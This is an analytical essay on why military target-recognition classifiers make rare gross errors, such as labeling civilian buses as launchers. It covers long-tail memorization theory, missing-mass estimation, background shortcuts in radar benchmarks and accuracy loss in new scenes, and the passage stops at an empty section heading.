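# Rare gross errors in machine target recognition, and whether better accuracy removes them

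## What target-recognition software does and what a gross error is

Automatic target recognition software finds objects in sensor data and sorts them into types, such as "tank", "truck" or "civilian bus". Radar operators once did something similar by ear, judging the type of aircraft from the sound of the returned signal. Modern systems use a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to assign inputs to categories. Classifiers are often very accurate on the kind of data their developers test them on, but they occasionally make gross errors. A gross error is an answer that a competent person with the same view would find obviously wrong, such as "missile launcher" for a city bus. Any misclassification, gross or not, is catastrophic if it leads to deaths or other irreversible harm.

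Armed forces already use this software, most visibly in decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets and leave people to decide whether to attack. The US military's Maven Smart System, developed by Palantir, combines drone video, satellite images, maps and intelligence reports. Defense officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the US campaign there, Operation Epic Fury, or about one every three minutes (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The figure covers the whole system, so it does not show how many of those targets were first labeled by an image classifier.

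Some attack drones use recognition software in the last stage of flight. A pilot picks the target on a screen, and the drone then tracks it and steers itself the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Air-defense systems sort radar tracks into aircraft, missiles, drones and birds, sometimes with only seconds to do so, and some can fire without a further human command. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

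### From sensor to decision

The data that target-recognition software works with depends on the sensor. An ordinary camera records reflected light. An infrared camera records heat, so a running engine appears as a bright patch and a cold one fades into the background. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and computes a picture from the echoes. It works at night and through cloud, but the pictures are grainy, distorted and hard for people to read. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly.

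The software first has to detect the vehicle, which means finding the part of the picture worth classifying. An early design from Lincoln Laboratory, which Zhou and colleagues date to 1993, worked in stages. A fast pass threw out empty background, a slower one separated real targets from clutter, and then the system decided what type of target it had. Many current detectors draw boxes around objects and assign category probabilities to each box in a single pass.

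Detection alone is still hard. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway. The detectors only had to mark persons and vehicles, not tell a tank from a van. The best came close to 30% average precision, a score that combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector finds. The score also penalizes badly placed boxes, so 30% does not mean that the detector missed 70% of the objects. Every model had trouble with small objects seen from the air, and the researchers concluded that capable systems still need training on military data.

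Once the vehicle has a box around it, the classifier turns the pixels inside into one number per category. For example, it might give 0.91 for "launcher", 0.06 for "truck" and 0.03 for "bus". The software then reports "launcher" with a confidence score of 0.91, which users often read as the probability that the answer is right, though that reading may be wrong. The numbers for the listed categories add up to one, so an object of any other kind still gets one of the listed labels unless the designers have added a way to answer "unknown".

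The software then passes the answer on only if its score meets a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the launcher passes. Lowering the threshold lets through more real targets but also more objects that are not targets, and raising it lets through fewer of both. Radar engineers have long used detectors that automatically adjust the threshold to the surrounding clutter to keep the false alarm rate constant.

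A classifier may do the same calculation in a decision-support system as in an autonomous weapon. The decision-support system presents detections that pass the threshold to a person as proposals, whereas in the autonomous weapon they can trigger an attack.

### How developers count errors

Developers split their labeled examples into a training set, which the classifier learns from, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how well it does on new examples. Accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right.

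*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) shows how such software is trained and tested, and how much a good score can depend on the procedure. The researchers adapted a model that handles both text and images to name objects in radar pictures from MSTAR, a collection that US government laboratories made in 1995 and 1996. They trained it on 3,112 pictures and tested it on 2,778. The pictures covered ten vehicle types, including two tanks, a truck and a bulldozer, plus a simple geometric test object. The best version was right 98% of the time, but the team chose it by its test score from several versions saved during training. The average over the five versions they compared was just under 96%. Each vehicle type was also represented by a single physical vehicle, which appeared in both sets, seen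 from 17 degrees for training and from 15 degrees for testing. The model therefore only had to recognize the same vehicle from a slightly different angle, which is easier than recognizing other vehicles of the same type.

An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the test set that produced it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran one general-purpose image model on images of military vehicles cut from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the one with the poorest footage. They note that nobody can test such a model on every possible image, so developers have to judge it on a finite sample.

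Accuracy also lumps together mistakes of opposite kinds. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has a worked example, a classifier tested on 600 images, of which 150 show trucks:

| | Classifier answers "truck" | Classifier answers something else |
|---|---|---|
| Image shows a truck | 13 hits | 137 misses |
| Image shows something else | 5 false alarms | 445 correct rejections |

On the question "truck or not?", the classifier is right in 458 of 600 cases, or 76%. A program that never answered "truck" would be right in 75%. The classifier misses 91% of the trucks (top row). Its false-alarm rate, the share of non-trucks it labels as trucks, is 5 out of 450, or about 1%. But it answers "truck" only 18 times, and 5 of those answers are wrong.

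If the targets were trucks, a miss would leave an enemy vehicle free to fire, and a false alarm could kill people in a vehicle that wasn't a target. Moving the detection threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which one the developers chose to reduce.

### Similar tanks, mislabeled buses and civilian passengers

Most classification errors are mix-ups between things that look alike. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) reports how a system for civilian traffic classified 1,416 passenger cars. The system labeled 45 as SUVs, 78 as "unknown", and none as buses or commercial trucks. The military equivalent is mistaking one armored vehicle for another. Ramirez and colleagues found that their model's main confusion was between the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, and the BTR-70,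 a personnel carrier. They suspect this was partly due to how they had converted those image files. Both vehicles are military, so someone deciding whether to attack might well have made the same decision under either label. But the mix-up could be catastrophic if one's own side drove one type and the enemy the other.

Calling a bus a launcher is a different sort of mistake, because it puts a civilian object in a military category. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) documents a similar error in infrared imagery. Researchers trained a detector on eight vehicle types, including an SUV, using real night-time footage for some viewing angles and computer-generated images for others. In testing, it labeled the SUV a BTR-70, an armored personnel carrier, 57 times. The researchers traced the error to the SUV's warm hood, which from certain angles sat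 about where the carrier's hot exhaust would be. After they made the computer-generated images of the SUV more realistic, the count fell to 24.

In that experiment, the detector also labeled an anti-aircraft gun as a BTR-70 in 66 cases, so confusing two military vehicles affected the results about as much as confusing a family car with an armored carrier. When the SUV errors fell by more than half, the detector's overall score rose only from 94.6% to 95.7%, so a summary score can barely reflect a change that would matter a great deal to the SUV's driver.

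It is harder to tell whether all 57 were gross errors. The definition depends on how a competent person would judge the same view, and the vehicles were one to two kilometers away at night, so a trained observer might also have hesitated over some of those frames.

Errors on daylight pictures are harder to excuse. In *Quantum-Cognitive Tunnelling Neural Networks for Military-Civilian Vehicle Classification and Sentiment Analysis*, Maksimovic, Bohdanets and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional network and one of their own design, which borrows a formula from quantum physics, to separate military from civilian vehicles. The conventional network labeled civilian trucks with white cabins as military, though armies seldom paint their trucks white. The new network's mistakes seemed more understandable because the trucks it got wrong did resemble army trucks. In a follow-up, *Quantum-Tunnelling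 Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026), both networks misclassified a fire truck and a truck with a red cabin, possibly because some training pictures showed red flame from tanks and guns firing. This evidence comes from a handful of pictures, and the researchers were judging their own network by eye. But they say the two networks may be about equally accurate overall, and if so, a classifier's accuracy does not determine what kind of mistakes it makes.

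Some gross errors are harmless because nobody could act on them. One version of the radar model in Ramirez and colleagues' experiment occasionally produced names of vehicles that do not exist, such as "D-72". An operator would notice that at once. Labeling a blurred bus "launcher" is more dangerous because the system ordinarily reports launchers.

The software can also correctly recognize a vehicle that is carrying civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Drawing on Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, Shabibi writes that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were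 farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

If Barakat's account is right, the strike was a terrible mistake but not a misclassification, because the software correctly reported a vehicle. The outline of a car at night doesn't show who is inside or where they are going, so a more accurate classifier would have given the same answer, perhaps sooner. Preventing such deaths takes other information and time to look for it. Reports of "AI errors" in war often fail to distinguish this kind of case from misclassification, which makes it hard to tell what better software could fix.

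### Stadelmann's argument

In a 2025 preprint, *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann offers a general explanation of why systems that do well on average also make mistakes that look stupid to people. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) expanded the preprint under the same title for the journal *AI and Ethics*.

Developers train a model by choosing a flexible mathematical function and adjusting it until its outputs match the labeled examples as closely as possible. A trained classifier estimates how probable each label is for a given input. Stadelmann illustrates training with a curve fitted through eleven points. Where the points are close together, the fitted curve follows the true one well. Where there is a wide gap, no points constrain the fitted curve, and it can be far from the true one. It still returns a value there, with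 no sign that the value is a guess. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set and assume that future inputs will resemble it. So the model can be right on average and for typical inputs but wrong in any given case.

The claim that machines err differently from people rests on the fact that a model reproduces statistical regularities in its examples, while a person also uses knowledge of causes and context. Stadelmann gives the example of a language model that was asked an altered version of an old riddle about a surgeon. The altered version stated outright that the surgeon was the boy's father, but the model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which is the correct answer to the usual riddle found all over the internet. The 2026 version adds a hypothetical military case in which software ranks a site as a likely target because it matches patterns from earlier conflicts, although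 the site has since become a civilian logistics hub.

Stadelmann calculates that if an inspection system is right about 95% of image patches and an item takes 30 patches, the chance of at least one error per item is 78.5% (1 − 0.95³⁰). This assumes that errors on different patches are independent. Patches of one item share lighting, material and camera, so errors are likely to cluster, and the true figure would then be lower. The term "stochastic" can mislead, because a trained classifier will normally give the same answer every time it receives the same image, and the randomness comes mostly from which image it receives next.

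The argument is persuasive about where errors can come from, but it doesn't show that gross errors are unavoidable. A model may not go wrong where there is a gap in the examples, and developers might fill the gap or have the software decline to answer.

As accuracy improves, gross errors might decline along with ordinary ones, or they might make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Stadelmann's reasoning fits either outcome, so only measurement can show which one occurs.

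People make mistakes too, and Stadelmann and colleagues accept that a machine may outperform the average person at a given task. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths could then prefer the machine despite its strange mistakes. To resist that conclusion, one has to show either that the strangeness does damage, for example because reviewers fail to anticipate such mistakes, or that attacking a bus any soldier would have recognized is a wrong that is not reflected in the number of deaths.

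## Why limited training data leaves some rare cases wrong

Stadelmann's fitted curve could go wrong wherever there was a wide gap between the points. Training data for target recognition have many such gaps, because sensors can pick up such varied things. A training set may hold thousands of pictures of buses, nearly all ordinary ones in daylight. It may have a single picture of a bus with steel plates over its windows, and none of a bus with mattresses tied to the roof. These rare kinds, which researchers call the long tail, are so numerous that together they make up a noticeable share of the objects a system has to classify.

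### Kinds with one example or none

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) analyzes how a long tail affects learning. It models each class, such as "bus", as a mixture of many subpopulations, some far more common than others. A subpopulation is a group of inputs that the learning algorithm treats alike, so it need not be a category people have named. All its members have the same correct label.

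Suppose one of 50,000 training pictures shows a bus with plated windows. Such buses may make up about one in 50,000 of the vehicles the system will encounter, in which case their label is worth learning. Or the picture may be a freak so rare that the system will never encounter another like it. The training data look the same in both cases, so an algorithm can learn the useful single examples only by learning the freaks too. Feldman calls this memorization. A model has memorized an example's label if it gets the example right after training on it, but would probably have got it wrong if that example had been left out of the training data.

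Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to memorize:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a kind that appears exactly once in the training data. One worked example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, with the ith most common kind having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. A model that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

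The lowest achievable error matters more for gross errors. It comes entirely from kinds that have no training example, which make up about 17% of new inputs and whose labels can only be guessed. With ten equally common labels, a guess is wrong nine times in ten, so the minimum error is about 15%. With two labels, a guess is wrong half the time, and the minimum falls to 8.5%.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the same effect in real classifiers. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% portions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and compared the models that had trained on a given photograph with those that had not. For 1,462 test photographs, or 2.9% of the test set, leaving a single memorized photograph out of the training data lowered the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of them,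 only one training photograph had such an effect. Memorization mattered much less for handwritten digits, which vary little, so the percentage for military images could be quite different.

Memorization can also cause gross errors. If the only training picture of a plated bus is mislabeled "launcher", no other picture contradicts the label. As long as most labels are right, the best strategy in Feldman's model is still to memorize this one, and the classifier may then call every such bus a launcher. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that the theory lumps together rare examples and mislabeled ones, which need different remedies. People can correct the mislabeled ones if they check one-of-a-kind examples by hand.

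A model also needs enough capacity to store exceptions. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example, restated here for vehicles. Typical civilian vehicles lie at the left of a line, military vehicles in the middle and a few odd civilian ones at the right. A classifier that can divide the line at only one point puts the odd civilian vehicles on the military side. If half of all vehicles are civilian and a tenth of those are odd, its error cannot fall below 5% however much data it gets. A classifier that can divide the line at two points can get close to zero error if the groups are far enough apart. Feldman's analysis also implies that compressing a model reduces accuracy most on rare groups, which is a concern for software that must run on a small drone.

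### Estimating what the training data missed

The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that never appeared in the training data. It can be estimated even though nobody has recorded those kinds. Alan Turing's team found a way to do this while deciphering the Enigma code in the Second World War, as Maurer (2022) recounts in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*. Turing's co-worker I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and statisticians now call it the Good-Turing estimate.

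Take a kind that makes up a share p of all inputs. The chance that n independent training examples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the missing mass. Adding up over all kinds gives

expected missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that the same kind turns up exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because any one of the n examples could be the hit and the other n − 1 have to miss. Adding up over all kinds and dividing by n gives

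expected share of single examples = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by one in the exponent, which hardly matters when n is large. So the share of training examples that are the only one of their kind estimates the missing mass. This is because, if we set one training example aside, its kind is missing from the rest exactly when it was the only example of that kind.

If 4,000 of 1,000,000 training images are each the only one of their kind, then about 0.4% of new inputs will be of a kind the classifier has never seen. This share is called the missing mass. The bound in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) implies that the typical error of this estimate is at most about 0.08 percentage points for a million examples, whatever the distribution. The estimate can therefore distinguish 0.4% from 1%, but an error of about 1 in 1,300 is too large to show that the missing mass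 is below one in a million.

The calculation assumes that someone can sort the images into kinds. Images never repeat exactly, so Maurer uses distance instead. A new image counts as unseen if it lies farther than a chosen distance from every training image, and the estimate is the share of training images with no neighbor that close. The guarantee is weaker, with a typical error of up to 0.26 percentage points for a million images. The estimate also depends on which distance is chosen and how it is measured. Almost every new image counts as unseen if the distance is very short, and almost none does if it is very long. If distance is measured pixel by pixel, two pictures of the same bus in sun and shade can be farther apart than pictures of a bus and a launcher parked in the same spot. A figure like 0.4% therefore means little unless the developers also say how they grouped the images.

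The examples must also be independent, and frames from a video are not. A drone that films an odd truck for ten seconds may produce 300 images of it. None of them counts as a single example, although the drone met the truck only once, so the estimate comes out too low. Counting encounters instead of frames would make it more accurate. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) treats near-duplicates as reducing the number of independent examples a model has learned from. The thousands of MSTAR pictures in Ramirez and colleagues' experiment are an extreme case, because they show only one vehicle of each type.

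### How slowly the gap closes

How fast the missing mass shrinks depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose that the kth most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/kᵃ, with a above 1. After n examples, kinds more common than about one in n have probably turned up, and rarer ones probably have not. The boundary lies where 1/kᵃ is about 1/n, which means at k = n^(1/a). The kinds beyond a given k have a total frequency proportional to k^(1 − a). Putting in the boundary value of k gives

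missing mass ∝ n^−(1 − 1/a)

The table starts from a missing mass of 0.4% with a million images. A smaller a means a heavier tail.

| a | Power of n | Missing mass with 10 million images | Images needed to reach 0.04% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1/2 | 0.13% | 100 million |
| 1.5 | −1/3 | 0.19% | 1 billion |
| 1.2 | −1/6 | 0.27% | 1 trillion |

A tenfold cut takes 100 times the data at a = 2 and 1,000 times at a = 1.5. Progress is slow because most new images show kinds that the training set already has. Developers can do better than the table if they deliberately search for rare kinds or generate pictures of them, but they have to know what to look for.

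The same mathematics may explain why classifiers improve slowly with more data. Experiments with large neural networks had shown that error falls as a power of the amount of data, typically with an exponent smaller than 1/2, whereas standard theory for models of fixed size predicts 1/2 or 1. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies a toy algorithm that stores every labeled example in a table and fails on anything not in the table. The algorithm's error rate is the missing mass, so a long tail is enough to produce the slow curve derived above, though real networks might have such curves for other reasons. Hutter calls the toy model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning but believes it captures at least one true cause. He leaves open whether the formula for the exponent holds beyond the toy model.

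### No estimate works for every tail

Promising a very low risk requires an estimate with a small relative error. An error of 0.08 percentage points hardly matters if the missing mass is 0.4%, but it matters a great deal if the missing mass is 0.0001%. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can guarantee an arbitrarily small relative error for every distribution, even with unlimited data. For any estimator, there is some distribution on which its relative error keeps exceeding a fixed percentage, with at least a fixed probability, at ever larger sample sizes.

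Their proof uses distributions in which frequencies roughly halve at each step. Each step has a pair of kinds, one three times as common as the other, and nobody knows which is which. Suppose the training data contain one kind from a rare pair but not the other. The absent kind may be the less common of the two, or it may be the more common one that happened not to turn up. The missing mass is 7/5 as large in the second case as in the first, but the data are identical, so any estimator must give the same answer in both cases.

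The theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds. The fixed percentage and the fixed probability in the proof are both only about one in ten thousand, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the largest values that would work. The Good-Turing estimate also becomes accurate in relative terms if the tail follows a power law like the one in the table. It fails for some tails that thin out very quickly, but these leave less missing mass. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) likewise finds that guaranteeing relative accuracy requires some assumption about the distribution. A developer who claims that unseen kinds make up less than one in a million inputs is therefore relying partly on such an assumption, and should state it.

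### Pictures that do not contain the answer

Some errors would remain even if the training data covered every kind of case. Suppose that 100 distant vehicles all produce the same blurred infrared blob, and that 70 of them are trucks and 30 are buses. The best possible classifier labels them all as trucks and gets 30 wrong. More training data would only give a more precise estimate of the 70–30 split. A sharper sensor or a second look from another angle might help by adding information the image lacks.

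Feldman's basic model leaves such cases out because it assumes that subpopulations do not overlap. Hutter adds them as noisy labels, where the same input can have different labels. Part of the error then remains no matter how much data is added. Another part shrinks fairly quickly as the model learns how often each label is right, and a third part shrinks slowly because of the long tail.

Errors on ambiguous pictures are seldom gross, because a person could not tell a truck from a bus in them either. They can still be catastrophic, since 30 of those vehicles are buses. Sorting a system's mistakes by cause helps in deciding how to reduce them, because more pictures of odd buses help with buses that the classifier has not learned to recognize, but not with buses that nobody could recognize from that distance.

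### Whether such errors are inevitable

Whether the theorems make errors on rare cases inevitable depends on several conditions. One is that new kinds of cases keep appearing. If there are only m kinds, all equally common, the expected missing mass after n random examples is (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/m), which falls exponentially as n grows. With 1,000 kinds and 10,000 examples it is about 0.005%, and every further 2,300 examples cut it by a factor of ten. A system that sorts a fixed set of vehicles at a depot gate could come close to this. On a battlefield, people constantly repair, camouflage, overload and improvise vehicles, so a long tail of rare kinds is a more reasonable assumption.

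Another condition is that the label of an unseen kind is hard to work out from the kinds already seen. Birthdays meet this condition, because a person's name gives no clue to the date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) expect that if 20% of the birthdays in a language model's training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The label of a bus with mattresses on its roof is easier to work out, because the bus still has the long body and rows of windows of other buses, and the classifier may have seen mattresses on vans.

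Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, tested this kind of carry-over. They gave networks three pictures of handwritten digits and asked for the sum, with 9 the rarest digit in the training data. Most of the test combinations had never occurred in training. A network that processed each digit separately and then combined the results was still accurate, while one that took in all three pictures as a single input did much worse. In another test, the first design could handle pairs of symbols even when it had seen each symbol only once, provided it had memorized them. So a network can correctly classify a kind of case it has never seen, but whether it does depends heavily on how it is built.

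Carry-over does not remove the long tail, because features can be rare too. Zhou, Ma and Ge also analyzed a simple linear model in which the features follow a power law. Up to logarithmic factors, their upper bound on its error falls as n^−(1 − 1/a), the same slow rate as before, though the actual error may fall faster. Other assumptions give differently shaped curves. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) discusses data built from parts by fixed rules, where the error depends on how many rules the model can infer and follows an S-shaped curve.

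A classifier can also apply features learned from one class to an object of another. The infrared detector that mistook an SUV's warm hood for a carrier's exhaust would have been less likely to do so if it had learned nothing about exhausts. Features learned from other cases can therefore cause gross errors as well as prevent them, and the theorems do not establish how likely each outcome is.

The last condition for these errors is that the system has to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors of this sort, but is useless. With limited data, a system must either guess or decline to answer. Declining only helps if the software can recognize that an input is unfamiliar, which is a separate problem.

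The missing mass is not the rate of gross errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier has a missing mass of 0.4%, that it gets three-quarters of the unseen kinds right, and that one in ten of its mistakes on the rest puts a civilian object in a military category. Those gross errors would then occur on one input in 10,000. The real fractions have to be measured. The missing mass is not an upper limit on gross errors either, because a classifier can also fail on kinds it has seen. Bolatov and colleagues note that Feldman's theory also gives no upper limit on error.

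Without these conditions, we can only say that a system that must answer every input will sometimes have to guess if new kinds keep turning up, and that its training data alone cannot guarantee that it will guess right. Even the Good-Turing estimate of how often this happens assumes that the training examples come from the same population as the inputs in use. Military training images often come from test ranges or earlier wars. A type of bus that is missing from those images may be on every street of the next city, and counting the kinds that appear only once in the training data would not reveal this.

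## How accuracy falls when conditions differ from the training data

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. An unfamiliar bus in another city is one example, but the surroundings, weather, sensor or viewing angle can also change while the vehicles stay the same.

A change in conditions is especially harmful if the classifier has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the object. If every launcher in the training pictures stands on sand and every bus on asphalt, the classifier can label them all correctly from the ground alone. It may then mislabel a bus on sand as a launcher, and a test set with the same pattern won't reveal the problem.

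Radar images provide good public evidence on both problems because researchers have recorded the same vehicles in different places and from different angles.

### Recognizing a vehicle by the grass around it

MSTAR, an American collection of radar images from the 1990s, has been the standard test for radar classifiers for more than 25 years, and modern networks score about 99% on it. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measures how much of that score can come from something other than the vehicle.

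Shaya used a general-purpose image network first trained on ordinary photographs. One version was then trained and tested on whole MSTAR pictures, and identified the vehicle correctly 99.1% of the time. Another was trained and tested on pictures with a black square over the middle, which hid the vehicle and left only a border of ground 16 pixels wide. It still identified the hidden vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten types.

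The grass reveals the vehicle type because of how the pictures were taken. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the height, density and water content of vegetation affect how it reflects radar. Each vehicle type had its own typical contrast between vehicle and ground, and that contrast was nearly the same in the training and test pictures. The researchers then used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among team members, to split the credit for correct answers among the vehicle, its radar shadow and the ground. The ground's share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks. The networks at the two extremes had accuracies of 97.2% and 98.2%, so accuracy did not show how much they differed in their reliance on the ground.

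The network that scored 73.3% never saw a vehicle, so it had to use the grass. Its score shows that the grass contains information that often identifies the vehicle, but not that a network trained on whole pictures depends on it. A version that saw only the vehicle was right 98.5% of the time. Shaya also cites an experiment by Belloni and colleagues in which blanking out the ground cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. That classifier had never seen blanked pictures, so the blanking itself may have caused some of the drop. Moving the vehicles to a different place is a fairer test.

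### The same vehicles in new places

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, describe a collection that allows such a test. The team, from China's National University of Defense Technology, wanted to replace MSTAR, which more than half of the studies in the field still used. They flew a radar on a drone around 40 models of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses and trucks, in a city, a factory, a woodland and two open areas. Shaya repeated the blanking experiment on their pictures, with these results:

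| Accuracy | Whole picture | Ground only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The random split allows the same shortcut as MSTAR, even though the collection covers five scenes. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues seldom moved the vehicles, because moving them was slow and expensive. The drone took many pictures of the same vehicle in the same spot, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set.

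The last two rows come from networks trained only in the open areas. The network that saw whole pictures was right on 96.8% of held-out pictures from those areas, but on only 22.8% of pictures from the city, factory and woodland. Accuracy there rose to 30.8% when Shaya showed only the vehicle in both training and testing, so the ground was now lowering accuracy instead of raising it. The gain appeared in all three new scenes but was smallest in the woodland.

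The shortcut explains only a small part of the drop, since accuracy fell from 94.7% to 30.8% even in the vehicle-only version. That version still included some background, because Shaya left a square of 80 by 80 pixels visible and the typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45, so roughly two-thirds of the square was ground or shadow. But the vehicles themselves also look different on radar in a cluttered place, and ignoring the background cannot fully correct for that. Liu and colleagues explain that buildings can block the radar's view of a vehicle, and that echoes from nearby trees can overlap with the vehicle's own.

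Liu and colleagues' own results are similar. They tested ten networks, which scored between 76.4% and 96.4% on the random split and between 12.9% and 33.6% in new scenes. A developer who chose the network with the highest random-split score, SARATR-X, would have got one that was right only 19.5% of the time in new scenes. HDANet did best in new scenes but had scored a middling 89.1% on the random split.

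HDANet may have done better because it was also trained to mark which pixels belong to the vehicle. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) supports that explanation with artificial pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickups, in which the type of vehicle was linked to the setting. Most standard training methods failed almost completely when the combinations changed, while methods that separated the vehicle from its background did well. Even so, HDANet's 33.6% on radar images is a poor score.

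### New angles and gaps in the library

Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees below the horizontal) and tested them at the angles left out. Every network was trained on the same number of pictures, 230 of each vehicle type, regardless of how many angles they covered.

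Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A 15-degree gap did the least harm in the middle of the range, where a network trained at 30 degrees was right 71% of the time when tested at 45 degrees. No network did better than 42% when tested at 60 degrees. The usual MSTAR test has a gap of 2 degrees, so 99% accuracy on it doesn't show how well a network would do on pictures from a drone that flies higher or closer than the one that took the training pictures.

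Training at more angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer pictures. It might help with far more pictures at every angle, but Shaya did not test this. Liu and colleagues had more data, but the accuracy of their best network, trained at 15 degrees, still fell from 63% at 30 degrees to 21% at 60 degrees. Changing the direction around the vehicle from which it was viewed mattered at least as much. Networks trained on views from only a sixth of the directions around each vehicle were right at most 29% of the time from the other directions. Changing the radar's frequency band did much less harm, and the best network was still right 89% of the time.

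Armed forces compare new pictures with a reference library that has many angles for some vehicles and few for others. Another of Shaya's experiments came closer to this situation. Shaya trained the network on pictures of 30 vehicle types at two angles and of the other ten at only one, then tested it on all 40 types at the angle the ten lacked.

At a gap of 45 degrees, the network got only 9.0% of the ten types' pictures right, down from 22.4% when the library had no pictures of any of the 40 types at the test angle. Adding such pictures for the other 30 types therefore made the results worse for the ten that still lacked them. The network labelled 89.5% of the ten types' pictures as one of those 30 types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. At a gap of 30 degrees, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 28.7%, and at 15 degrees the effect was small.

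Shaya's explanation is that the network uses the viewing angle as a shortcut. During training, only the 30 types appeared from the steep angle, so the network learned that any picture from that angle must show one of them. The problem is hard to notice because the network did well on those 30. An army might have pictures of enemy launchers from every angle but pictures of local buses from only one. If the same effect holds there, the classifier would tend to label a bus seen from a new angle as one of the types it has pictures of from many angles, which could be a launcher.

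These experiments don't show how often that would happen. All 40 types are civilian, and each label is a particular model, so many of the wrong answers may have confused one car with another. Liu and colleagues also ran a test with ten military vehicles added, but they took those pictures from MSTAR, so a network could tell the military vehicles from the civilian ones by the different radar and the American grass, without learning anything about what makes a vehicle military. The results are good evidence that errors overall become common when conditions shift, but only indirect evidence about gross errors.

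### Pretraining on more radar pictures

Developers have hoped to solve these problems with foundation models, which learn from many unlabeled pictures before training on a smaller labeled set. SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar pictures. Shaya found that it made better use of the ground than the network pretrained on photographs. With the vehicle blanked out, it was right 79.2% of the time on MSTAR, compared with 73.3% for the other network. It did not solve the problem of new scenes, where it was right 16.8% of the time on whole pictures and 26.1% when shown only the vehicle. Shaya suggests that filling in radar pictures may teach a model a lot about the texture of terrain, but has not tested this.

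*XuanJian-DINOSAR* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a newer model, with 96.7% accuracy under familiar conditions and between 35% and 49% in new scenes. The woodland was again the hardest scene. After training at 15 degrees, the model was 80% accurate at 30 degrees and 60% accurate at 60 degrees, far above Liu and colleagues' results.

However, the model had already seen more than half of the test pictures, without labels. Wu and colleagues describe keeping test pictures out of the unlabeled collection, but they list ATRNet-STAR's entire standard training set of 68,091 pictures among its sources. The scene-change test takes 77,791 pictures from the same pool of 97,375, so at least 48,000 of them must also be in that training set. Even so, the model got most of the test wrong. Its scores are probably a better guide to performance when a developer already has unlabeled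 pictures of the new place than when a drone arrives somewhere unfamiliar.

### Reports from the field

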